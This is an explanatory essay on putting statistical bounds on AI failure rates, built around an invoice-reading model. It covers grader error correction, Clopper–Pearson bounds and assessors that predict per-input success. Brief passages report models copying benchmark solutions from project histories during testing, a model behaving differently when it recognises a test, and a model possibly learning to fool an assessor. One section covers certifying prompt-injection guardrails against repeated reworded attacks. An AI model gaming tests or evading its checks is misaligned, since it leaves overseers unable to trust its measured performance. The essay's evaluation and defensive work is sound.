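Clerks are expensive, so a supplier may want a language model to do the grading. When the model being graded is highly accurate, even a low rate of grading errors can produce more false flags than there are real failures. Suppose the reader gets 0.3% of 10,000 pages wrong, which is 30 pages. The grader catches 27 of them but also flags 1% of the 9,970 correct outputs, or about 100. Nearly four in five of the 127 flagged outputs are therefore correct. The raw failure rate is 1.27%, and the supplier would wrongly conclude that it had broken its promise, even though the true rate of 0.3% is comfortably within the promised limit.

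Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a correction that epidemiologists have used since the 1970s. Let p be the share of outputs that the grader passes, q₁ the share of correct outputs that it passes and q₀ the share of wrong outputs that it flags. The true accuracy is then

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

In the example, p = 0.9873, q₁ = 0.99 and q₀ = 0.90, so θ = 0.8873 / 0.89, or 99.7%. The formula removes a bias whose direction depends on the model's true accuracy. If a grader passes 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, the raw score is too high for any model with a true accuracy below 75% and too low for any model above it.

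The formula's weak point is that someone has to measure q₁ and q₀ by comparing the grader with people. Suppose clerks check the grader on 1,000 correct outputs. It should wrongly flag about 10, but 7 or 13 would not be unusual. With 7, the formula puts the reader's failure rate at 0.6% instead of 0.3%. With 13, it gives an accuracy slightly above 100%. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. In one of their examples, checking about 200 items by hand narrows the interval to a width of ten percentage points, which may be enough to compare two mediocre models but is too wide to support a 99% promise.

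The formula also becomes unreliable when the grader is poor. Its denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, measures how well the grader separates right outputs from wrong ones, and it is zero for a grader that flags both equally often. When the denominator is close to zero, dividing by it magnifies any error in the other terms.

Fiedler (2026) adds in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the same grader can be much better at judging one model than another. On a set of biology questions, one grader's denominator was 0.09 with answers from Google's Gemma 3 and 0.38 with answers from Qwen 2.5. In the worst case he found, correcting two models' scores with a single set of hand-checked answers produced a confident estimate that the less accurate model was better. A supplier that has checked its grader on Reader 3.2 therefore can't assume the check holds for 3.3.

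When failures are as rare as the promise requires, using the grader as a filter is simpler. Clerks check all 127 flagged outputs to count the real errors, then check a random sample of the outputs the grader passed to estimate how many errors it missed. False alarms then take up some of the clerks' time but no longer distort the failure rate.

### Leaked questions and wrong answer keys

Even with perfect grading, a test is unreliable if the model has already seen the questions. In 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from open-source projects. The industry widely used it to measure progress, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls it increasingly contaminated. For some problems, every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the human programmers' fix.

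OpenAI also found that some of the tests reject correct solutions. It audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of those had this fault. Because the audit covered only these problems, 59.4% is not the rate for the whole set. If all the other problems were sound, the overall rate would be about 16%, which is still enough to make high scores unreliable.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. In July 2026 it published an audit of that set too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some were too strict, too vague or misleading, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.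 Keeping the problems out of training would not have prevented this copying, because the models found the answers during the test.

The invoice supplier can avoid much of this by testing on pages that customers received after the model's training ended, and by running the system without access to the clerks' answers. Secrecy won't help if a model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test. The supplier should also use the final test pages only once. Suppose engineers try 20 versions of the reader on the same 1,000 pages, and each has a true failure rate of 1%. If their errors are independent, the luckiest version will probably make five errors or fewer, and anyone who picks it for its score will think they have halved the failure rate.

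Errors in the answer key are a particular problem for a promise this strict. If the clerks record the wrong balance on 1% of pages, a perfect reader will score only about 99%. The third clerk should therefore recheck every page where the reader and the clerks disagree, as well as a random sample of the pages where everyone agreed. Rechecking only the disagreements would find just the clerical errors that lower the reader's score. If the clerks and the reader both took the subtotal for the balance, the page would still count as a success.

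## Turning test results into a bound on failures

Suppose Reader 3.2 reads 3,000 randomly chosen pages without a mistake. Its measured failure rate is zero, but the supplier can't promise that rate, because a model that fails on one page in 10,000 has a 74% chance of the same result. The supplier has to work out how high the true failure rate could be before such a result becomes implausible.

### When the test finds no failures

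If the failure rate is p and the pages are independent draws from the class, the chance that n pages all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The supplier picks a small probability δ, usually 5%, and finds the rate at which a clean run would have exactly that chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = δ, so p = 1 − δ^(1/n).

This p is the upper bound, with a confidence level of 1 − δ, or 95%. The bound is false only if the true failure rate is higher than p, and in that case a test run with no failures had less than a 5% chance of happening.

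Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the same formula for small medical trials and use it to decide how many patients to recruit. Their example is cisplatin, a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses any hearing, the doctors can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 28%. That is far enough below 31% to justify a larger trial, but it is still high, and Carter and Woolson warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a few patients showed no harm.

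At 95% confidence the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three", for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death. For the invoice reader, 3,000 clean pages support a failure rate below about 0.1%. The promise of 99% needs only 299. A promise of one failure in a million would need about three million clean pages, and grading them would take 100,000 hours if two clerks each spent a minute on every page.

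The bound is not a best guess. Some analysts start from a prior, a distribution that expresses what they believed about the failure rate before the test, and update it with the results. If they consider every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely beforehand, their average estimate after 3,000 clean pages is 1/3,002, or 0.033%, a third of the bound. A supplier that pays compensation for each error and budgets for a rate of 0.1% would set aside three times as much as that estimate implies. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious 95% limits can backfire in this way when people use them in later calculations. They prefer priors that contain real information, because different priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting advice. (Another standard choice halves the estimate to about 0.017%.)

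Drug regulators ask companies to use the rule of three to classify how common a side effect is if it never appeared in the trials and turned up only after the drug went on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, this can make some side effects look more frequent than they are. One advantage of using the bound in a promise to a customer, though, is that the two sides don't have to agree on a prior.

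### When it finds some

Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, published a method that works for any number of failures, with charts for planning the sample size. Chaudhary and colleagues note that earlier work on certifying language models relied on it too. If the test finds k failures in n pages, the upper bound is the rate p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of δ:

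Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summed over i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i pages from n. With k = 0, this becomes the zero-failure formula. A spreadsheet can compute the bound at 95% confidence as BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k).

Now suppose that the supplier's random sample has 3,000 invoices, with these invented results:

| Pages | Number | Failures | Observed failure rate | 95% upper bound |
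|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 2,700 | 3 | 0.11% | 0.29% |
| Scanned | 300 | 6 | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| All | 3,000 | 9 | 0.30% | 0.52% |

The overall bound is 0.52%, well below 1%, so the 99% promise stands. However, the promise assumed that 20% of pages would be scans, and only 10% of these pages are. The supplier therefore has to correct the stated mix before relying on the bound.

For scanned invoices alone, the test doesn't support a 99% promise, but it doesn't quite rule one out, since a model with a true failure rate of 1% would make six or more errors on 300 scans about 8% of the time. More testing would show whether the model meets the promise. If the true rate is near the observed 2%, the supplier has to improve the model or exclude scans before making it.

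A supplier can also use the method to decide how many pages to test. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, it needs 299 pages with no failures, 473 with one, 628 with two or 773 with three. But it has to choose the number of pages before it starts. If it tests 299 pages, finds one failure and then adds 174 more to try to pass at 473, it gives itself two chances. A model with a failure rate of exactly 1% would pass at one of the two stages about 7.6% of the time, instead of 5%, and each further extension would raise that figure.

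Statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson bound exact because, as *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) explains, its stated confidence holds at every sample size, while many simpler methods only approach theirs as samples grow. A 95% bound is therefore true at least 95% of the time, but not necessarily exactly 95%. *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) calls the method far too conservative for most failure rates, especially those close to zero. With 300 pages, for example, the lowest 95% bound the method can give is 0.99%, so for any model that fails less often than that, the bound is true in every possible sample.

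According to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), some regulators nevertheless require exact methods because they remove the risk that the true confidence falls below the stated one. Exact intervals are wider, so a supplier who bases a promise on one has to test more pages, but the customer gets a safer bound.

The formula also needs every result to be a pass or a fail. If the clerks gave half a mark for the right amount in the wrong currency, the supplier would need another method. *Exact, narrow and fast* recommends the Gaffke interval, which bounds the average of graded scores with the same kind of exact guarantee.

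### Pages that fail together

These calculations assume that every page is an independent draw. Suppose instead that the supplier asked 60 companies for 50 invoices each. A company's invoices usually share a template, so if the model misreads one, it will probably misread others. The supplier therefore learns less from 50 pages that share a template than from 50 pages with different templates.

Survey statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ between the results for two pages from the same company. It is 0 if the results are independent and 1 if all of a company's pages pass or fail together. With m pages from each company, the sample is worth roughly

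n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent pages. For ρ = 0.1, that is 3,000 / 5.9, or about 508. The observed failure rate of 0.3% now corresponds to about 1.5 failures in 508 pages, and if we put those numbers into the Clopper–Pearson formula, the bound rises from 0.52% to about 1.1%. The 99% promise no longer stands. (This is an approximation, and it gives up the exact guarantee.)

The promise would fail at any correlation above about 0.08, and nine failures are too few to tell 0.08 from 0.03 or 0.2. The supplier can at least check whether the nine failures came from nine companies or from one. A better test would use three pages from each of 1,000 companies. These take as long to grade as 50 from each of 60, but at the same correlation they give as much information as 2,500 independent pages, so the bound is about 0.55%.

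The correction is necessary because the promise covers invoices from companies outside the 60. The original bound would be correct if a customer only ever received invoices from those 60 companies and the supplier drew the test pages at random from all those invoices. The same reasoning applies to agents. An agent that fails a task once will often fail it again, so ten runs on each of 100 tasks don't count as 1,000 independent tests of how it handles new tasks.

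### Many slices and many candidates

A procedure with 95% confidence can give a false bound one time in 20. If a supplier publishes separate bounds for ten slices and the results are independent, the chance that at least one bound is false can be as high as 40%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction. The probability that at least one bound is wrong is never more than the sum of the probabilities that each is wrong, whether or not the errors are independent. To keep the total chance of error to at most 5% over ten slices, the supplier allows 0.5% for each slice and computes each bound at 99.5% confidence. The correction raises the bound for scanned invoices from 3.9% to 5.1%. For a slice without any failures, the supplier now needs 528 test pages to support a 99% promise, up from 299.

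The correction also lets the supplier test the promise for the original mix of 80% digital pages and 20% scans. The supplier computes each slice's bound at 97.5% confidence, which gives 0.32% for digital pages and 4.3% for scans, and both bounds then hold at least 95% of the time. The weighted sum is 0.8 × 0.32% + 0.2 × 4.3% = 1.1%. This calculation is cautious, and a more refined one might give a bound under 1%, but on this evidence the supplier shouldn't promise 99% for the original mix.

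Choosing among candidate versions of the reader requires the same correction as testing several slices. If engineers test a single version on 1,000 pages and it makes five errors, the upper bound on its error rate is 1.05% at 95% confidence. If they tested 20 versions on those pages and picked this one as the best, they have to compute the bound at 99.75% confidence, which gives 1.5%. Different versions of the instructions and different thresholds for declining a page also count as candidates.

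### Choosing instructions with a certificate

*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) applies this correction to language models that screen text for attacks, such as instructions hidden in a document to hijack another model. Engineers control such a guardrail mainly by writing its prompt, which tells it what to block. A stricter prompt misses fewer attacks but blocks more harmless text. The goal is to find the prompt that lets the most harmless text through while keeping the share of missed attacks below a chosen limit.

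The first procedure, CPS, has a program write 20 prompts from training examples, tests them all on separate examples, and computes a Clopper–Pearson bound on each prompt's missed-attack rate. The researchers accept a 10% chance that at least one of these bounds is false, so they allow each bound a 0.5% chance. CPS discards every prompt whose bound is above the limit and, of those left, picks the one that lets through the most harmless text.

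The correction makes a limit much harder to meet when data are scarce. One of the datasets, Deepset, provided 149 attacks for this step. A prompt tested alone could miss at most nine of them and still be shown, with 90% confidence, to miss fewer than 10% of attacks. A prompt tested as one of 20 candidates could miss at most five. For that limit, CPS found no acceptable prompt on Deepset with either of the two models tested. Across all 12 combinations of model, dataset and limit, it found none in four.

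A second procedure, CRISP, uses the results for earlier prompts to write better ones. This creates a problem that the Bonferroni correction for a fixed list doesn't solve, because each new prompt depends on the test data and the search can gradually fit itself to those examples. CRISP limits what the search can learn from them:

1. It computes a bound for the new prompt on the training examples. If that bound is already above the limit, it rejects the prompt without touching the test data.
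2. Otherwise it computes a bound on the test data too. If the training bound is the higher of the two, CRISP reports that one, so the search learns only that the prompt passed the check.
3. If the training bound turns out to be too optimistic, CRISP reports a rounded result from the test data and charges it to a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the search stops.

CRISP found an acceptable prompt in all 12 combinations, but CPS sometimes found a better one. On BIPIA, a larger dataset, with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and a limit of 10%, CRISP's prompt let through 58% of harmless texts, while CPS's let through 84%. Every prompt that either procedure approved, including these two, stayed within its limit on a final set of fresh examples.

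The researchers also repeated CRISP on 50 random divisions of BIPIA. With the limit on missed attacks set at 20%, it approved a prompt in 49 divisions, and at 30% it approved one in all 50. None of the approved prompts exceeded the limit on the final examples, though a few violations would have been acceptable because the method allows an error about one time in ten. The method leaves considerable room for error, since prompts approved at the 20% limit missed 9% of attacks on average. All 50 divisions drew on one pool of examples, so they are weaker evidence than 50 new datasets would be.

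The certificate covers one attempt per attack. An attacker who can reword a blocked message and try again has a much easier task. In one test, an attacker could try up to 100 versions of each of 30 attacks. The prompt from an ordinary optimiser eventually let through about 80% of the attacks, while CRISP's prompt for the 10% limit let through at most 7%, or two attacks. With only 30 attacks tested, two failures give a 95% upper bound of about 20% on the failure rate.

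### Bounds from the training data

All of these methods need test examples that the model was not trained on. Labelled examples are expensive, so it would be convenient to train on all of them and still get a bound. But training picks the model that does best on those examples from an enormous number of possible models, which raises the same problem as the 20 versions on a much larger scale.

Theorists have treated it in the same way. A PAC bound (for "probably approximately correct") holds at once for every model that training might choose. In its simplest form, it applies the Bonferroni correction to all of them. If each candidate takes b bits to write down, there are up to 2ᵇ candidates, and with probability 1 − δ every one of them satisfies

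true failure rate ≤ training failure rate + √((b · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

For a model with a billion 16-bit parameters and a million training examples, the square root is about 74. A failure rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is true but useless, which researchers call vacuous. Other classical bounds measure the range of candidates in subtler ways, but Lamb and colleagues describe them as typically vacuous for modern networks too.

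PAC-Bayes bounds divide the allowance for error, δ, unevenly among models. Before seeing the data, the researcher gives every possible model a weight, with the weights adding up to at most 1. A model with a larger weight gets a larger share of δ and so a tighter bound. One common choice is to give a model that takes b bits to describe a weight of about 2⁻ᵇ. The formula stays almost the same, but b is now the description length of the trained model, so a model with a short description gets a tight bound even if longer descriptions were possible. Lamb and colleagues credit this approach with the first useful bounds for deep networks, by Dziugaite and Roy in 2017, and later for language models.

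Their own work applies it to models that judge other models' outputs. They start from an existing judge and freeze it. They then train a tiny adaptor, a set of extra numbers that adjusts the judge to new safety rules, and round those numbers heavily. In the smallest version for a judge with 8 billion parameters, the adaptor has one number for each of 32 layers, at 2 bits each, plus a shared scale of 16 bits. The whole adaptation fits in 80 bits. The frozen judge adds nothing to the length as long as nobody chose it using the examples in question. (Lamb and colleagues are not aware that these public datasets were in the judges' original training data, but they can't rule it out.)

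A simple adaptor like this gave useful bounds for all five judges on all four datasets. On BeaverTails, with about 300,000 examples, the judges were wrong on 16% to 21% of fresh examples, and the 95% bounds were between 17% and 23%, never more than two percentage points above the measured error. On Egida, with only 792 examples, the errors were 14% to 20% and the bounds were 36% to 40%. A standard adaptor takes between 0.8 million and 28 million bits on BeaverTails, and its bound was 100% in every case, although its actual error was two to seven points lower than the simple adaptor's.

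A held-out test set usually gives a better bound than PAC-Bayes. When Lamb and colleagues set aside part of the training data for testing, the resulting bound beat the PAC-Bayes bound once they held out about 10% of Egida (about 79 examples) or about 1% of Aegis, a dataset of 29,000 examples. The PAC-Bayes bound was better with smaller held-out shares. On BeaverTails, the two bounds stayed within three points of each other.

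The gap is wider for a promise as strict as 99%. If a model makes no errors on its training data and its adaptor takes 80 bits, then by the reasoning behind the zero-failure bound, the supplier would need about 5,800 training examples to support a failure rate below 1%, compared with 299 held-out pages. Lamb and colleagues object that held-out bounds ignore how complex a model is and so can't explain why it generalises. That matters to a researcher, but not to a customer who just wants to know how often the reader fails. The lowest error bound in their results is 16.9%, for a judge with 8 billion parameters, the largest size they tried. PAC-Bayes bounds are useful when a supplier has too few labelled examples to spare any for testing, but they're still far too loose to support promises like the one for invoices.

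### Failures too rare to count

Counting can't support a bound much below 3/n. For rarer failures, a supplier needs an assumption about inputs it has not tested.

It can extrapolate from near misses if it has a score for how close the model came to failing on each page. One candidate is the probability that the model gave to a wrong answer, even when it returned the right one. (Many hosted models don't reveal these probabilities, as Jawad and colleagues point out.) A branch of statistics called extreme value theory shows that, under fairly general conditions, the scores above a high threshold u follow one family of curves:

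P(score > u + y) ≈ P(score > u) · (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale, and ξ controls how slowly the tail decays. The supplier fits both to the highest scores in its sample, then calculates the probability of reaching the score at which the model would fail.

The estimated failure rate depends heavily on ξ. Suppose 1% of pages score above u and the model fails at a score 9σ above u. If ξ is close to 0, the curve is an exponential and the estimated failure rate is about one in 800,000. If ξ is 0.1, it is about one in 60,000, and if ξ is −0.1, it is one in a trillion. In a sample of 3,000 pages, only 30 would score above u, and an estimate of ξ from 30 pages has a standard error of nearly 0.2, which is too large to distinguish these cases.

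The method also assumes that the rare failures are more extreme versions of the near misses. If the near misses in the sample are pages with faint print, the curve might predict how often the print is too faint to read. It can't predict failures on pages with two invoices printed on top of each other if the sample has none. The supplier can check the curve by fitting it to 3,000 pages and comparing its predictions with the highest scores in another 30,000, which clerks don't have to check if the score doesn't depend on the right answer. But this only tests the curve on scores about ten times rarer than the rarest it was fitted to, and a one-in-a-million failure is much rarer than that.

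Importance sampling is an alternative when the supplier knows what causes the failures. The tester includes the pages likely to fail far more often than they occur, then gives each of those results less weight. If D(x) is the probability of page x in the promised class and Q(x) is its probability in the test, a failure on x counts as D(x)/Q(x) of a failure. For the coffee-stained invoices (one in 1,000, with 40% misread), the tester could draw 500 of 1,000 test pages at random from real stained pages and expect 200 failures among them. Each counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a failure, so together they contribute 200 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.04% to the estimated failure rate. That estimate is far more precise than one from a random sample of the same size, which would contain about one stained page.

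For this to work, the supplier has to know how often stains occur. When a program generates the inputs, as in the work of Chaudhary and colleagues, D is known because the programmer set it. With customers' invoices, someone has to count stained pages, and if that count is off by a factor of two, so is the stained pages' contribution to the estimate. The test also has to include every important cause of failure often enough. If it leaves one out, the estimate will be too low, and the supplier won't be able to tell from the results. The supplier also can't use the ordinary Clopper–Pearson formula, because the results now have different weights.

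A supplier might instead multiply the failure rates of the reader and a second check. If the reader misreads one page in 1,000 and the check misses one misreading in 1,000, only one page in a million goes out wrong. Measuring the first rate takes a few thousand pages, but measuring the second takes a few thousand misread pages, which means collecting millions of pages. The supplier could test the check on planted errors, but it would have to assume that real errors are equally easy to catch, and a smudge that makes the reader mistake a 3 for an 8 may well cause the second check to miss the error too.

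## Predicting success on a single input

The 0.52% bound for Reader 3.2 applies to its average performance across pages. A clerk with today's invoices would rather know which ones the model will misread, so the supplier needs to make a prediction for each page.

The six imaginary driving systems in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* have the same average success rate, 62.5%, but differ in how well anyone can make such predictions. The paper turns this difference into a number. Let v be 1 if the system succeeds on input x and 0 if it fails, and let a(x) be a predictor's estimate of the probability of success. For one system and one user, with squared error as the penalty, the unpredictability is

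U(F) = min E[(a(x) − v)²], over all predictors a in the set F,

where E is the average over inputs drawn from the class and F is the set of predictors that someone can afford to build. In words, it is the average error of the best affordable predictor.

If system A succeeded on every straight road and failed on every winding one, a rule based only on bends would have an error of zero. F's failures follow no simple pattern, so a passenger may have nothing better than a constant estimate of 62.5%, which has an error of 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.23. Unpredictability also depends on the predictors. If someone noticed that F always fails near sunset, F would become predictable without any change to the car. But if success is pure chance, with a probability of 70% on every input, even the best predictor has an error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

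The paper's *validity envelope* is the largest part of the input class in which the success rate is at least ω and the predictor's average error is at most σ. For A, it would be something like "roads with few bends".

The condition on error is easy to meet at the high success rates a strict promise requires. A constant estimate of 99% for a model that is right 99% of the time has an error of 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. That looks much better than 0.23, but the estimate is the same for every page, so it can't help the clerk.

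### Training an assessor

An *assessor* is a separate predictor that estimates, for one input, whether the model will succeed. To build one for the invoice reader, the supplier would:

1. run Reader 3.2 on pages with known balances and record a 1 or a 0 for each;
2. describe each page by features that a program can measure without knowing the balance, such as resolution, tilt and the number of lines;
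3. fit a classifier that estimates the chance of a 1 from those features;
4. check its estimates on pages it was not fitted to.

The assessor only has to learn that the model tends to make mistakes when the print is faint and the page is tilted, so it doesn't need to be able to read invoices itself.

A good model produces few failures for training an assessor. Reader 3.2 made nine errors on 3,000 pages, which is too few to learn from. The supplier could add failures from its search for faults, such as the coffee-stained pages, but failures would then be far more common in the training data than in real use, and someone would have to rescale the assessor's estimates to the real failure rate.

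An assessor can run before the model does, so the model need not run on inputs it would probably get wrong. This saves computation and leaves no bad output for anyone to act on. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for pairs of models and assessors, forbids assessors to use the model's answer at all, partly because a model could otherwise learn to produce answers that fool the assessor. This rule makes assessors somewhat less accurate, since it is easier to judge an answer after seeing it.

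*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which four versions of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, reformatted messy data. A small assessor predicted success from features of the input and the model, with an average squared error of 0.125 for the largest version. The model's own confidence was more accurate, at 0.096, but obtaining it meant running the model. Rejecting only the inputs to which the assessor gave less than a 1% chance of success avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. This raised the share of correct answers from 55.2% of all inputs to 69.2% of those accepted, so nearly a third of the accepted answers were still wrong.

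### Scoring the predictions

The average squared error is called the *Brier score*. It is 0 for perfect predictions, and lower is better. An assessor's score gets worse if it ranks inputs badly or if its probabilities are too high or too low overall.

A user with a fixed tolerance for error has a more practical question, which is how many inputs the assessor can accept before the errors among them exceed the limit. The *accuracy–rejection curve* answers it. The tester ranks the inputs by the assessor's score, rejects the lowest-scoring ones first, and plots the model's accuracy on the rest. Here is an invented batch of ten difficult scans, of which the model reads seven correctly:

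| Assessor's score | Model's result | Share accepted with the cut-off here | Accuracy on accepted pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Right | 10% | 100% |
| 0.95 | Right | 20% | 100% |
| 0.90 | Right | 30% | 100% |
| 0.85 | Right | 40% | 100% |
| 0.80 | Wrong | 50% | 80% |
| 0.75 | Right | 60% | 83% |
| 0.60 | Right | 70% | 86% |
| 0.50 | Wrong | 80% | 75% |
| 0.30 | Right | 90% | 78% |
| 0.20 | Wrong | 100% | 70% |

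With a limit of 20% errors, the supplier can set the cut-off at 0.60 and accept 70% of the pages. With a limit of 10% or 5%, it can accept only 40%, because any cut-off low enough to include the confident mistake at 0.80 gives an error rate above 10%. The assessor's Brier score of 0.17 is only slightly better than the 0.21 for a constant estimate of 70%, but the four pages it rates highest contain no errors.

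Four pages provide little evidence, since the zero-failure formula supports only a claim that the failure rate is below 53%. A supplier who uses the same results to choose the cut-off also needs to correct for that choice, and the methods for certifying a threshold include such a correction.

### Simple assessors on real models

Pacchiardi and colleagues drew such curves for 41 language models. They had results for 38 open models on MMLU-Pro (11,383 questions) and BIG-Bench Hard (5,761 questions), and for three versions of GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro only. For each model they trained 12 baseline assessors by combining four ways of turning a question's text into numbers with three standard classifiers, which gave 492 pairs of model and assessor.

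One measure of an assessor is its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Most assessors were close to useless, with AUROCs slightly above or below 0.5, and the few that stood out were near 0.7.

With a limit of 20% errors, the best pairs still accepted a good share of the MMLU-Pro questions. This limit was not very demanding, because the most accurate model already answered 75% of them correctly. At 10% the share fell sharply, and at limits stricter than 5% it was near zero for every assessor. The ranking of the pairs also changed with the limit, so the best pair at 20% may not be the best at 5%.

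The researchers then applied assessors trained on MMLU-Pro to BIG-Bench Hard. The accepted shares fell again, and different pairs ranked highest. Learning which exam subjects a model is weak in does little to help an assessor predict how the model will do on puzzles.

These results are better evidence about the assessors than about the models. In the notation above, F was a small set of simple predictors that used only the question's wording, and a richer set might find patterns they missed. The models are also old now. But a supplier who trains a quick classifier on its test logs is building something very similar to these baselines, and should expect it to perform poorly at 99%.

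### Eighteen scales of demand

A better description of the input makes success easier to predict. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, rates each question on 18 scales of what it demands from whoever answers it, including logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences, attention, and how unusual the question is. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more", and as a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people can answer questions at each level as at the level below. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved without her knowing might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

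GPT-4o rated the questions using written rubrics, and its ratings agreed well with those that five of the researchers settled on after discussion. The resulting collection, ADeLe, has 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. The researchers ran 15 models on it, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and several versions of Llama.

The scales can explain why a model scores very differently on two tests of the same skill. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 answered 90.5% of questions correctly on GSM8K and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard. Both are meant to test mathematical reasoning, but typical GSM8K questions are at level 2 or below on the reasoning scales, while typical OlymMATH Hard questions are at about 4 or 5. The model's ability on those scales, meaning the level at which it succeeds half the time, was a little over 4.

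For prediction, the researchers trained one assessor per model on the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with an assessor that used word statistics and with a fine-tuned Llama model that read the whole question. These are the average AUROCs, weighted towards the more accurate models:

| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 18 scales and guessability | 0.84 | 0.81 |
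| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Word statistics | 0.81 | 0.74 |

On familiar tasks the fine-tuned model was as good as the scales, but training it took about 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model, while the scales took four seconds on a laptop. With whole benchmarks held out instead of single tasks, the scales' AUROC fell to 0.75, and that of the other two assessors fell much further.

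That is far better than the PredictaBoard baselines, though the results are not directly comparable. ADeLe mixes easy and hard tasks, so part of the assessor's job is to tell easy tasks from hard ones, which is easier than distinguishing between questions from the same exam. The researchers also removed about 12% of the questions because two grading models did not give clear, matching verdicts on GPT-4o's answers. This reduces noise, but real requests include ambiguous ones. Before the assessor can run, another language model has to rate each new input on all 18 scales, which may take more compute than trying a small model on it.

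### Why 88% is not a guarantee of 88%

A blog post about the work, Microsoft's *ADeLe*, reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. This does not mean that GPT-4o will be right 88% of the time when the assessor expects success.

The number is probably an AUROC rather than a share of correct predictions. The 2025 preprint of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* reports an AUROC of 0.882 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which is the closest match, and 0.870 for the Llama model. On new tasks, the figures were 0.852 and 0.843. An AUROC of 0.88 means that the assessor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 88% of the time, and it doesn't depend on how often the model fails.

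Even if the 88% figure were correct, a user could not work out from it how often the model is right on the questions the assessor accepts. GPT-4o answered 71.3% of the ADeLe questions correctly, or 713 in every 1,000. An assessor with 88% accuracy makes 120 wrong predictions per 1,000 questions. If all 120 are failures that it predicted would be successes, it accepts 833 questions, and the model gets 86% of them right. If all 120 are successes that it predicted would be failures, it accepts 593, and the model gets all of them right. The assessor's accuracy is 88% in both cases, and only the accuracy–rejection curve distinguishes them.

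Prediction accuracy is even less informative when the model is very good. If a reader is right 99% of the time, an assessor that predicts success on every page would be 99% accurate.

An AUROC of 0.88 could still be useful to the invoice supplier. If the assessor's scores for good and bad pages follow two bell curves of equal width, and the reader misreads 1% of pages, the supplier could catch 90% of the misreadings by sending about 36% of all pages to clerks, and the failure rate on the remaining pages would be about 0.16%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the clerks cost.

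The supplier might instead accept any page with an estimated probability of success above 99%. Then the estimates have to be *calibrated*: among pages scored at 99%, about 99% should turn out right. The *Nature* paper checks this by sorting predictions into ten bands and averaging the gap between the predicted and the actual success rate. For the 18 scales, the gap was about one percentage point on familiar tasks, two on new tasks and four on new benchmarks. The paper calls the one-point gap near-perfect, and for most purposes it is, but a promise of 99% success allows a failure rate of only one percentage point.

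### Task length as a predictor

For agents, a single feature can be surprisingly informative. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, records how long skilled people take over each task and fits an S-shaped curve to a model's successes and failures against that time. The model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter, because the model has to succeed more often. A curve of this kind has the form

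P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

An agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours fails half the time on tasks of that length, so the figure doesn't show that it can be left alone for a working day. The figure also doesn't give the agent's chance of success on a particular eight-hour task, since the agent may always succeed on half of these tasks and always fail on the rest.

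Neither horizon's success rate is close to the one promised for invoices. With β = 1, the odds of success are h/t. A hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have an 80% horizon of two hours, because an 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, which require a task a quarter as long. A 99% chance means odds of 99 to 1, so the task must take a person less than about five minutes.

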